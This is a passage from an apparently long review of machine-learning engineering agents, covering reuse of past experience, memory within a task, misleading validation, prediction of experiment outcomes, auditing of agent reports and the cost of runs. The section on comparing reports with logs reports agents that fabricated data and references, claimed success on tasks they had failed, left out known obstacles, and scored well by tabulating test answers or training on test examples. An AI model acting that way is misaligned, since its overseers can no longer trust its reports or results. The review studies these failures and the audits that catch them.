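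All five agents had a higher U when they kept their earlier work, by 3.0 to 21.3 points. But their lead in the best reward so far shrank steadily, from an average of 24.0 points after a quarter of the time to 15.7 after half, 6.5 after three quarters and 1.2 at the deadline.

### How much comes from submitting earlier

Because the curve starts at zero, an agent can gain a lot just by submitting sooner. Suppose both versions of an agent reach the same reward r with their first valid submission and never improve on it. Each version's U is then r × (1 − t/B), where t is the time of that submission, so the persistent version gains

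r × (t_reset − t_persistent) / B

The reset version of Kimi K3 made its first valid submission after 18.7 minutes on average, and the persistent version made its first after 9.5 minutes, or 9.2 minutes sooner. The reset version's average final reward, r, was 73.1, so the formula gives a gain of 73.1 × 9.2 / 30, or 22.4 points. The measured gain was 21.3. The table shows the same calculation for the other agents, along with an adjusted gain that Qin and colleagues calculated by starting each run's clock at its first valid submission.

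| Agent | Minutes to first valid submission, reset | Minutes, persistent | Gain in U from earlier submission (calculated) | Gain in U (measured) | Adjusted gain | Gain in final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 18.7 | 9.5 | 22.4 | 21.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.3 | 7.7 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 7.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.5 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
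| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Submitting a first solution sooner could account for nearly all of the gain for four of the agents and a little under two thirds of GPT-5.4's. This calculation is rough because it treats a first solution as if it were as good as a final one. It overstates the effect of speed for Sonnet, whose first solutions were also 7.0 points better when it had kept its earlier work. That improvement is why Sonnet still has an adjusted gain of 6.6.

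Qin and colleagues also subtracted the reward of each run's first solution. Every agent then scored slightly lower with its earlier work than without it, by 0.2 to 3.2 points, so experience helped the agents with their first solutions but not with improving them.

Only Sonnet ended with clearly better solutions on average, and most of the improvement came from two of the nine series. Sonnet's final reward rose by 41.2 points on equations and 18.5 on energy forecasting, but by an average of 1.2 points over the other seven series.

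Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs per series. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its gain in U varied by as much as 7.1 points, more than the gain itself. The results for individual agents are therefore uncertain, except for the large gains by Kimi and Sonnet. If persistence had no effect, all five agents would change in the same direction only one time in 16.

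The 30-minute limit also favours a quick start. When Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes per problem on one series, its gains in both U and final reward shrank as the limit rose. A nine-minute lead would hardly matter in a 24-hour competition, although experience could still save hours by preventing a long training run that was bound to fail.

An agent can also apply a lesson too broadly. In the first of a series of MLE-bench competitions, Opus 5 started a large cross-validation run, ran out of time and submitted nothing. It then wrote a rule for itself to save a valid submission within about three minutes. On a later competition, it followed the rule by training a small model on part of the data, made only two valid attempts and scored 0.978 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The reset version made eight valid attempts and scored 0.998. Other programs on the same machine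 also slowed this series, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

### Relevant notes and unrelated notes

The ablations of ML-Master 2.0 and similar agents did not show whether their lessons helped because they were relevant or whether any lessons would have worked. Qin and colleagues tested this on the energy-forecasting series with four of their agents. The agents began every task in a fresh session and received past experience only as written notes. Each note recorded a claim from an earlier experiment, the evidence for it and the conditions under which it should hold. One version of the agent got notes from earlier tasks in the same series, another got notes from an unrelated series, and a third got none.

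| Agent | Relevant notes: change in final reward compared with none | Unrelated notes: change in final reward compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +14.7 | +14.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.0 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.3 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gained just as much from the unrelated notes. This fits the suspicion that MLE-InsightForge's advice worked partly by changing how the agent approached its task. But some of the unrelated notes dealt with forecasting weekly health data or daily exchange rates, and a general lesson about forecasting could also apply to electricity. The test covers only four tasks per agent, so it can rule out a large advantage for relevant notes in this series but not a small one.

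Relevant notes improved the first solution for three of the four agents, by 2.6 to 5.9 points compared with unrelated notes. In one case, an agent followed its notes in modelling a daily pattern and then correcting the remaining errors. The agent was either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the published trace lists only the scaffold they share, Codex. It checked the new data and found that a day was 288 time steps long instead of 96. Its first solution had an error of 0.545, compared with 1.406 with unrelated notes, but the final errors were closer, at 0.413 and 0.477.

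Sonnet used its relevant notes less carefully on another task. The notes listed one type of model as the best one known, and Sonnet submitted a model of that type after 9.2 minutes, with an error of 0.588. With unrelated notes, it took 21.4 minutes, looked at more options and got an error of 0.543. With no notes, its error was 0.538.

Experience also helps some models more than others. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 36 long tasks, such as speeding up code and improving trained models, and scored them from 0 to 1. Experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 but lowered that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored higher than DeepSeek without it, by 0.017. Qin and colleagues saw a similar pattern within model families. Sonnet gained more than the stronger Opus in first and final solutions, and GPT-5.4 gained more than GPT-5.6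 Sol. Stronger models may gain less because they already know most of what the notes contain.

### What to remember within a single task

An agent that makes a hundred attempts at one problem soon has more history than fits in its prompt. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, compared ways of dealing with this. Their basic agent keeps the most recent attempts in full and drops the oldest. It also writes short lessons and chooses which of them to read before each attempt. They then changed one part of this agent at a time:

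- Folding replaces every attempt with a digest of a few sentences. The agent sees all the digests and can reopen any attempt in full.
- Compaction merges the older attempts into a single running summary.
- Deletion removes a lesson that the agent has not chosen for five attempts in a row.
- Merging combines a new lesson with an existing one if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8.
- Promotion puts a lesson in the prompt permanently, provided that it was in use when the agent set a new best score.

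Tam and colleagues tested each version with three models on ten MLE-bench competitions and on 50 problems from KernelBench, where the agent writes fast code for graphics processors. Unlike Jin and colleagues' scale, their scale for the competitions has fixed ends, with 0 for a submission with no real predictions and 100 for the gold-medal threshold. On this scale, the basic agent scored 70.5 with gpt-oss-120b, 86.1 with GPT-6 Luna and 93.2 with GPT-6 Sol. The table gives the percentage change from the basic agent.

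| Change to the agent | MLE-bench, gpt-oss-120b | MLE-bench, GPT-6 Luna | MLE-bench, GPT-6 Sol | Average over both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding | +7.9% | +4.2% | +1.6% | +8.6% |
| Compaction | +1.6% | +0.3% | −1.7% | +0.3% |
| Deletion | +4.7% | +1.7% | +1.0% | +4.1% |
| Merging | +4.5% | +1.2% | +0.9% | +2.2% |
| Promotion | +4.4% | +1.0% | +1.2% | +3.0% |

Folding did best with all three models on both benchmarks, which is unlikely to be luck. It kept an average of 42 earlier attempts on record in the prompt, compared with about six for the basic agent, and used a third fewer tokens. Compaction used as many tokens as folding but hardly helped, apparently because a single summary loses the details of individual experiments.

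The differences between deletion, merging and promotion are small, and the published table gives no margins of error. Individual runs show how merging and promotion can go wrong. In one competition, the agent had noted exactly which expression in its code tended to lack a closing bracket, but merging turned this note into general advice about balancing brackets. The same error came back at attempt 79, and the agent, with only the general advice, failed to fix it at attempt 80. In another competition, the agent promoted a rule for improving a decision-tree model. The rule stayed in the prompt long after the agent had switched to a neural network, which produced all 14 of its later best scores.

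Deletion worked well even though it removes lessons because the agent has not used them recently. A rule based on use did badly in Smyth and Keane's house-valuation system, but a language model depends less on its stored cases, and these lessons only have to last for one task. With gpt-oss-120b, deletion left 31 lessons at the end of a run, compared with 312 in the basic agent.

The strongest model, GPT-6 Sol, relied least on its lessons, choosing about one for every two attempts, while gpt-oss-120b chose six or seven per attempt. Folding also helped less on MLE-bench as models got stronger, partly because GPT-6 Sol was already close to the gold threshold.

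The prompt limit also matters. Tam and colleagues allowed only 32,000 tokens, although some current models accept a million. A model needs digests less when its whole history fits in the prompt, though a long enough history would exceed even a million tokens.

Related work supports keeping a full record that the agent can consult. *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites a short notebook after each attempt and can retrieve any earlier program or result from a complete log. On 49 open-ended programming problems, it scored 16% higher than the best of three evolutionary methods with one model and 21% higher with another. Evolutionary methods usually show the model only a few selected earlier programs, but they also search differently, so the agent's memory may not account for the whole gain.

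### Test scores between attempts

Tam and colleagues combined folding and deletion in an agent called MLEvolver, which is unrelated to Du and colleagues' MLEvolve. With GPT-6 Sol, it won medals in 16 of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite (72.7%). This rate is not comparable with standard medal rates because the agent saw test scores while it worked.

In the standard setup, Chan and colleagues give agents no scores. In their experiments, Tam and colleagues score every attempt with MLE-bench's own grader, give the agent the result before its next attempt, and count the best of the 100 attempts. The agent therefore uses the test answers both to decide what to try and to choose its final solution. The leaderboard lists LoongFlow in a separate table because of a similar practice.

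Other experiments give a rough idea of how much this adds. Using test scores only to choose the final submission raised the medal rate by about 5 percentage points for Brilliantov and colleagues' agent and by 9 to 13 points in the earlier experiments that *AIRA_2* cites. If MLEvolver's medal rate fell by 9 to 13 points, it would lose two or three medals and have 13 or 14 left, a rate of 59% to 64%. The true effect could be larger, because MLEvolver also used the test scores to guide its search.

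The number of attempts also matters. If 100 equally good solutions had independent errors, the best test score among them would be about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average, compared with about 1.2 for the best of five. Real solutions share many of their errors, which reduces the effect. But some test sets are tiny, and the one for identifying birds by sound has only 64 recordings. Brilliantov and colleagues found that an agent's search method also matters. When their agent made many separate attempts and chose between them by validation score, the solution it chose scored 6.8 percentile points below its best attempt on the test. The gap was only 1.9 points when the agent worked in one long session, perhaps because it kept using the same validation procedure.

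The comparison with other scaffolds is fairer because all of them used the same model and 100 attempts, and Tam and colleagues counted each one's best submission. AIDE won 13 medals, and OpenEvolve, an evolutionary method, won 14. If each scaffold ran once, MLEvolver leads AIDE by 2.2 standard deviations and OpenEvolve by 1.5, based on the run-to-run variation that Kim and colleagues cite for this set.

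Every version in the memory experiments also had the same access to test scores, so that access did not favour folding over compaction. But the digests contained true test results. An agent with only validation scores would store less reliable results in its memory, and folding might then help less.

KernelBench provides better evidence for folding, which raised the average speed of the code there by 8% to 19%. An agent that sees its code's speed and whether the output is correct has no unfair advantage, because a programmer can also time code and check its output as often as necessary.

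### Why one similar script worked best for DS-Agent

These results seem to conflict with those for DS-Agent. Guo and colleagues found that a single similar script worked best, adding more scripts made results worse, and written advice was less useful than code. Jin and colleagues' agent, however, did well with a large amount of written advice.

The main difference is how many attempts the agents had. DS-Agent has a single attempt in its deployment stage, so much of its score depends on whether the code runs, and a working script for a similar task is the best protection against bugs. Jin and colleagues' agent had 12 hours to fix its bugs, so it had more to gain from advice about choosing a model or setting up its validation data.

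Qin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their persistent agents could reuse old code, which mostly gave them a faster start. In a series of tasks about electricity transformers, Sonnet recognised that a new task had the same structure as the last one and adapted its whole forecasting program to the new data. Its first submission had an error of 0.532. On a task this similar, the reset version didn't catch up before time ran out. Its error started at 0.625 and fell only to 0.596.

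Relevance also seems to matter more for code than for advice. Random scripts helped GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 little, but notes from an unrelated series helped Sonnet as much as relevant ones did, because advice such as testing a forecast on later dates applies to many problems. MLE-InsightForge leaves out complete solutions because they are tailored to one competition's data and scoring rule.

The harm from extra material probably depends on the model and on how well the material is selected. Kim and colleagues' agent used a much newer model than GPT-3.5 but also did badly when its prompt included all of its skills, even those for other kinds of data. In Jin and colleagues' playbook mode, the specific lessons came only from the target's own domain, and the average score was as good as in skill mode. But on YouTube likes, DeepSeek V4 Flash did slightly worse with the playbook than with no insights.

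None of the three new studies tests whether a current model with hours to work does better with a single similar script or with written advice. MLE-InsightBench would suit such a test because its sources include both winning notebooks and the insights drawn from them.

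## Checks of experiment plans against what happened when they ran

An agent writes its experiment plan before it has any results, and four things can go wrong. The code may not run. The plan may not fit the task, so that even correct code produces a poor model. The validation set-up may test the model under easier conditions than it will face later, which makes the score misleading. Finally, the agent's report may misstate the result. A crash is obvious, but each of the other failures can leave a working program and a plausible score.

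Early agents often crashed and often made bad plans. Examples include DS-Agent with GPT-3.5 and the agents that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 on their benchmark, MLAgentBench. Recent models seldom fail to produce working code. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had three recent models write and run 288 changes to machine-learning programs. The researchers excluded only 19 of the changes from their analysis because a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction.

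Code can also run without carrying out the plan. In one of Bansal and colleagues' experiments, a model set its own time limit, stopped before training had finished and submitted a trivial prediction. An agent that looks only at the score will conclude that the idea was bad.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) describes an agent that avoided this mistake in a competition on magnetic interactions between atoms. When the agent gave its model an extra quantity to predict during training, the validation score fell. The agent saw in the log that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the model was still improving. It kept the idea, trained a larger model for longer and reached the bronze threshold. Further changes raised the solution to gold.

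### A forecast that relied on missing data

One of Jin and colleagues' targets shows how badly validation can mislead. The task is to forecast how much electricity Estonian customers with solar panels will produce and consume each hour. The error is the average absolute difference between the forecast and the true value. The competition releases its test data one day at a time. The newest data on production, consumption and individual customers, including the capacity of their solar panels, are always two days old.

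In one run without insights, the agent's final program forecast each hour using running averages that extended to two hours before that hour, along with customer data from the same day. These numbers were always available during validation because the training file covers the past in full, and the program's error was 29.24. In the private test they did not exist yet, so the program filled the gaps with zeros, and its error rose to 234.15.

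To forecast noon on Thursday, for example, the program needs figures up to 10 a.m. on Thursday but has none later than Tuesday's. Zeros take the place of the missing figures, so the customer appears to neither make nor use electricity. The agent overlooked the delay here, although elsewhere in the same program it had allowed for it by using single past values only if they were at least 48 hours old.

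| Final program | Validation error | Private-test error | Private-test error divided by validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without insights | 29.24 | 234.15 | 8.0 |
| With insights | 31.91 | 57.12 | 1.8 |

The program written with insights differs in three ways. It calculates its averages only from values at least 48 hours old. It matches each day with the customer data from two days earlier, in both training and testing. It predicts production per unit of solar capacity, then multiplies by the capacity, which grows over time. These results come from single runs, but the averages over six runs are similar to them, with private-test errors of 228 without insights and 64.8 with them.

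An agent choosing between the two programs by validation score would have picked the one that did four times worse on the private test. A larger validation set of the same kind would not have helped, because every example in it would have contained the same unavailable figures. A better check, described in one of the insights, is to make forecasts from several past dates, hiding whatever nobody would have known on each date. Even the better program had a private-test error nearly twice its validation error. Some of the validation conditions may still have been too easy, or the test period may have been harder to forecast.

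### Why the best of many scores is too high

A sound validation set-up still gives an inflated figure if the agent tries many solutions and reports the best score, as in the earlier example of five equally accurate models. For n equally good solutions whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the best score exceeds the true quality, on average, by

σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Zₙ)]

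where each Z is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 20 solutions, the expected maximum is about 1.87.

The agent loses nothing by its choice here, because any of the 20 would have done equally well. It loses quality when the solutions differ and a lucky one beats a better one. Let τ be the standard deviation of the solutions' true quality. The solution with the best score is then better than the average solution by

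1.87 × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

while a perfect choice would be better by 1.87 × τ. If τ and σ are both one percentage point, the top score is 2.64 points above the average. The chosen solution is really only 1.32 points above it, and the best available solution is 1.87 points above. The agent gets 71% of the gain it could have had and reports twice the gain it got.

### How much agents lose by choosing on validation scores

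*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss on MLE-bench Lite by comparing the medal rates of agents that could use private-test scores with those of agents that used only validation scores. These agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and used different search methods, including greedy search, which always works on the solution with the best score so far.

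| Agent | Gain in medal rate when test scores guide both the search and the final choice |
|---|---|
| Tree search | 9.4 points |
| Evolutionary search | 12.4 points |
| Greedy search | 15 points |
| AIDE (greedy search with a different set of prompts) | 16.6 points |

When the agents searched by validation score and used test scores only to choose the final submission, they still gained 9 to 13 points. That was all of the gain from using test scores for the tree-search and evolutionary agents, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents. Most of the loss therefore came at the end of a run, when the agent had already written a solution that would have won a medal but submitted a different one.

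These figures probably overstate what better validation could achieve. Choosing by test score also favours solutions that score well on the test data by luck, so it would yield extra medals even if all the solutions were equally good. The same bias affects the remedy Toledo and colleagues tried. They took the three solutions with the highest validation scores and counted the one that did best on the test, which added about 10 points. An engineer trying this on a new problem would need fresh data to choose among the three.

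AIDE's validation scores also became more misleading as its runs went on. Over 24 hours, the medal rate they implied kept rising, while the true rate levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues suspected overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later tested that explanation by removing the agent's control over scoring.

They split each competition's training data once. The agent trained its models on 80% of it. A separate program scored every solution on another 10%, whose answers the agent never saw, and used the last 10% only to choose the final submission. With this arrangement, the agent beat an average of 71.8% of human entrants after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. When it split the data and reported the scores itself, it beat 56.8% and 56.3%. (These figures come from the paper's table of results. Its text gives slightly smaller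 gains, of 13.0 and 18.4 points.)

Choosing the final submission on the untouched 10% made little difference, though it should have helped a lot if the agent had been overfitting to the 10% that guided its search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that the earlier decline came mainly from noisy scoring. An agent that makes a new split for each solution may keep a solution because its split was easy. With a fixed split, an easy set of examples raises every solution's score, so the order of the solutions changes less. Agents that score their own solutions can also make mistakes in the scoring code. In one run, a bug gave a solution perfect validation scores on any data, so no later solution could replace it.

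Fixed scoring would not have revealed the fault in the electricity forecast. If the 10% had come from the same historical file, with every figure filled in, the faulty program would have scored well on it too.

### Predicting a result before running the experiment

Training is slow and ideas are easy to generate, so an agent could save a lot of time by predicting which of its plans will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model reads about two research ideas with the same goal and picks the one that did better on a set of benchmarks. It reports that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best general-purpose models, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that retrieved related papers.

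Bansal and colleagues asked newer models to predict a score instead of making a choice. They took eight competitions from MLE-bench Lite and started each from a program that would have placed near the middle of the leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed 12 changes per competition and ran them. Five models then predicted the score after each change from the task, the current program and its score, the idea behind the change, and the exact change in the code.

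The researchers expressed every change in score as a multiple of σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes in that competition. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in actual changes that a straight-line fit to the predicted changes accounts for. R² is 0 if the two have no linear relation and 1 if they lie exactly on a line. The last column of the table is calculated from their published figures.

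| Model | R² | Direction of change right | Expected gain from the model's favourite idea, as a share of the best idea's gain | Actual change per 1σ of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% | 0.62σ |

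The fourth column is the square root of R² and assumes normally distributed scores. It is the same ratio as the 71% in the example of noisy validation scores, because a guess about an experiment and a noisy measurement of it both estimate the true result with some error. An agent that runs the one idea Opus 5.5 picks should gain about 70% as much over the average idea as it would by running the best idea.

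Bansal and colleagues emphasise that all five models underestimated large changes. When a score changed by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2σ on average. But any imperfect forecaster will underestimate the largest outcomes, since these partly result from things it could not foresee. An agent deciding what to run has only the prediction, and needs to know what change usually follows it. The slope of actual change against predicted change is R² divided by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report. For Opus 5.5, this gives 0.49/0.61, or 0.80. An agent should therefore expect somewhat smaller changes than the models predict.

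Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on spotting toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one set of tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. More reasoning helped the three strongest models but not the other two. The models' predictions were no more optimistic for their own ideas than for other models' ideas.

The 82% may overstate how well a model would do in practice. To get a mix of good and bad outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes meant to lower the score in half of the cases. These were plausible changes rather than sabotage, and many raised the score instead, but a model could still get some directions right by recognising what the proposer intended. An agent at work can't use that cue, because it chooses among ideas that are all meant to help.

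Records of earlier experiments improve such predictions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experiments in nine research settings, which cover training and running language models. Knowledge from past experiments raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27 for new experiments in the same setting. This correlation is 1 when the predicted order is right and about 0 when it is random. In a search with a fixed number of experiments, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger with records from the same setting and 11.6% larger with records from other settings. Adding records could help more than switching to another model. However, the experiments behind the records took over 171,000 hours on H100 graphics processors.

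### Choosing between proposals that nobody has run

Many research plans don't quickly produce a score to predict. A proposal for detecting deception in AI systems, for example, may take months to carry out and longer to evaluate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge such proposals as well as experienced AI safety researchers can.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals, which researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement between them was 53% before the discussions and 68% afterwards, counting only the revised judgements they were strongly confident in. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree on which proposal was better 77% of the time.

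The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points for 92 independent pairs, so this result is only about two standard deviations above chance. Almost all the other models were closer to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on other tasks. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers.

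The test is too small to rank the models, and the human figure is also uncertain. It uses one researcher's score for each proposal, and the two scores in a pair often came from different people. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

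The correct answers in TASTE are researchers' preferences, and nobody ran the proposals to see which would have worked. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also relies on human judgement, using reviewers' soundness scores for 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. A model that disagrees with the experts on such a test may occasionally be right.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals with papers from 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature up to 2025. They took up the same problems as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from models rated the models' proposals lower than the 2026 papers. The gap was widest for expected success and narrowest for presentation.

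### Comparing reports with the record

*RIDAR* (2026) compares each statement in an agent's report with the agent's log to distinguish several kinds of error. A result is fabricated if the log has no record of the work behind it. A report misdescribes real work if the log contradicts the description, as when DS-Agent's log listed a newer version of a language model than the program had used. A report inflates its findings if it overstates how certain or general they are, or leaves out an important limitation.

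*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes several incidents of fabrication by agents for earth science. After a download failed, agents filled variables with random numbers and gave the variables names that suggested they were output from a climate or weather model. In one literature review, 7 of the 21 references had never appeared in any of the agent's searches. The developers now use a program that blocks any code with the random-number pattern, and another check that compares references with the sources the agent retrieved. The developers chose which incidents to describe, so these examples don't show how often agents fabricate results.

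*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 case in which an agent claimed to have succeeded at all eight of its tasks, but a check verified none of them. Instructions in the prompt had not prevented the false claims, which stopped once the scaffold required verification before accepting a result. Omissions persist in newer models. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

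For *Automating ML for Science* (2026), researchers had three models from different companies each check the logs of the same 40 agent runs for misconduct, and none found any. To test the models, the researchers also gave them runs with known cheating, and every model caught every case. Even if the models miss nothing, finding no misconduct in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. The models may also miss subtler cheating than the test included.

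Planting errors gives a better idea of what auditors miss. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers altered 25 claims to make the results look better than they were, then asked audit agents to find the false claims and support their findings with evidence from the log. They repeated this with five different sets of claims. Auditors did better on DiscoveryAgent's own records than on those of two other systems, and the gap was larger for weaker models. How well an auditor can check a report therefore depends partly on how the agent kept its records.

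A report can also match the log and still mislead. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their agent on 20 research tasks, and its scores beat the best published results on 11. When they read the code by hand, they found only 6 of the 11 free of problems. On a set of questions about company finances, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, built a table of the test questions with their answers, and scored 1.0 against a published best of 0.78. On another task, it had trained on the test examples. In other cases, it had used a ready-made model that had probably been trained on the test data or had already been trained on a very similar task. Several of the scores, though real, therefore did not measure the ability to solve a new problem.

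### Failures that retrieved cases prevent or cause

Retrieved cases help most reliably by preventing crashes, as they did in DS-Agent's deployment runs. This benefit matters less now that models can usually debug their own code. A case can also cause a crash, as one of HASTE's stored skills apparently did.

The electricity forecast shows that an agent can also use past cases to correct a misleading validation set-up. The useful advice came from competitions on COVID-19 case counts, retail sales and the number of small businesses in US counties. A search for cases about energy would have missed these competitions, which resembled the Estonian task because some figures arrive late. Each piece of advice also came with a condition that the agent could check against the new task.

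Without such a check, an agent may copy a method that doesn't suit the task, as Sonnet did with its notes in one of Qin and colleagues' tests. The risk is greater with full code, which contains many choices with no recorded reason. A script that uses running averages up to two hours before the forecast would work very well for a task where data arrive every hour. If an agent had copied that script into the Estonian task, it would have repeated the original mistake and passed validation.

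Case banks can also preserve lucky scores, and a retrieval rule that ranks cases by score will select for that luck. In the example where true quality and measurement error have equal variance, half of the stored solution's apparent advantage is luck. Scoring each solution once more on unused data before storing it would remove this bias from the record, but it would require holding some data back.

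Retrieving past cases cannot make an agent report its own results honestly, and a false report does more damage once it enters the case bank, because a later agent has no reason to doubt it and may not have the original log. Storing the program, its output and the data split with each case would let a later agent or an engineer rerun the experiment.

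## What a run costs

A run has up to five kinds of cost: the model provider's charge for tokens, computing time for training (usually on a rented graphics processor, or GPU), building the case bank if the agent has one, failed attempts, and a person's time to check the attempts that seem to have worked. Developers often publish only the token cost, so a price of a dollar or two per run can be a small part of what a user pays for a model that works.

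### DS-Agent's two prices

Guo and colleagues give the cost of the model calls in each of DS-Agent's stages, at 2024 prices:

| Language model | Development run | Deployment run | Saving per deployment run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $1.60 | $0.135 | $1.465 |
| GPT-3.5 | $0.06 | $0.0045 | $0.0555 |

Deployment runs are cheap because the agent adapts a stored script, but the development runs that produce those scripts also cost money. With GPT-4, one development run on each of the 12 tasks costs $19.20 in total (12 × $1.60). Each later task saves $1.465, so the savings cover the development cost from the 14th task onward (19.20 / 1.465 ≈ 13.1). With GPT-3.5, the savings cover it from the 13th.

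The break-even point depends on how many runs it takes to fill the bank. If a user ran each of the 12 development tasks five times, as Guo and colleagues did, the 60 runs would cost $96, and the bank would pay for itself only from the 66th task. But a user who needed models for those 12 tasks anyway would get the bank at no extra cost.

This assumes the cheaper run is good enough. Guo and colleagues tested the two stages on different tasks, so their results don't show how much quality a user loses by choosing the cheaper one. Their prices also leave out GPU time, the GPT-3.5 calls that turned Kaggle notebooks into text, and the human work of choosing competitions and writing task descriptions.

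### How 24 million tokens cost less than $2

In *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, Jin and colleagues report an average token cost of $1.72 for a run without insights, $1.88 with skills and $1.95 with a playbook. The run without insights used 24.0 million input tokens and 115,000 output tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.44 per million input tokens and $1.32 per million output tokens, so that run should have cost about $10.71, not $1.72.

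Most of the input was repeated text. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold resends the run's history with each one. If the first call contains 10,000 tokens and each of the next 199 adds 1,000, the 200 calls send 21.9 million tokens in total, but only 209,000 of them are new. Providers can store (cache) their processing of the repeated part and charge less for it. The cached price here was $0.014 per million tokens, about one thirty-first of the normal price.

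The published figures also imply how much of the input came from the cache. If u is the number of uncached input tokens in millions, then

0.44 × u + 0.014 × (24.0 − u) + 0.15 = 1.72

where 0.15 is the cost of the output. This gives u = 2.9, so the cache supplied about 88% of the input.

| Type of token | Millions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 21.1 | $0.30 |
| Uncached input | 2.9 | $1.27 |
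| Output | 0.115 | $0.15 |

The uncached 12% of the input accounted for about three quarters of the bill. In the invented example, only 1% of the input was new. The real share was higher, perhaps because the agent read long files or the cache expired while a model was training.

Caching also kept the playbook affordable. The playbook added 6.1 million input tokens to the average run but only 23 cents to the bill, because most of the added text was the same in every call.

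### Paying for the insights

Jin and colleagues spent $903 on model calls to assemble the insights, or $1,544 including the runs they repeated during development. The table shows both amounts spread over different numbers of tasks, with one skill-mode run per task.

| Tasks | Share of the $903 per task | Total with tokens | Total if the insights cost $1,544 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $90.30 | $92.18 | $156.28 |
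| 100 | $9.03 | $10.91 | $17.32 |
| 1,000 | $0.90 | $2.78 | $3.42 |

Unlike DS-Agent's bank, the insights made the average run slightly more expensive, so they never recover their cost through token savings. They do lead to better models, but a user could also get those by switching to a stronger language model. On the two targets where Jin and colleagues tried both, a run cost an average of $12.75 with GPT-6.1 Sol and no insights, compared with $1.75 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and skills. At a difference of $11 per run, the insights become the cheaper choice from the 83rd run. GPT-6.1 Sol also did better on one target and only slightly worse on the other, so it is probably the better choice for someone with a few dozen tasks.

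A library of only the 16 improvement insights, which on their own produced most of the gain, would cost $317. The 12 domain insights cost only $22, but the program writes them from the competition insights, which cost another $565. At average prices, adding a competition later costs $3.82 for the new competition insight and $1.83 to rewrite the domain insight.

### Adding computing time

Jin and colleagues' prices leave out the GPU, although they report how long each run used one. A run without insights took an average of 228 minutes, or 3.8 hours, on an RTX A6000. The GPU therefore costs more than the tokens if it rents for more than about $0.45 an hour. At an assumed price of $0.50 an hour, the costs per run would be:

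| Insights | GPU hours | GPU cost | Token cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | $1.90 | $1.72 | $3.62 |
| Skills | 4.87 | $2.43 | $1.88 | $4.31 |
| Playbook | 4.95 | $2.48 | $1.95 | $4.43 |

Skills added 16 cents to the token bill but 53 cents to the GPU bill, because the agent worked for longer.

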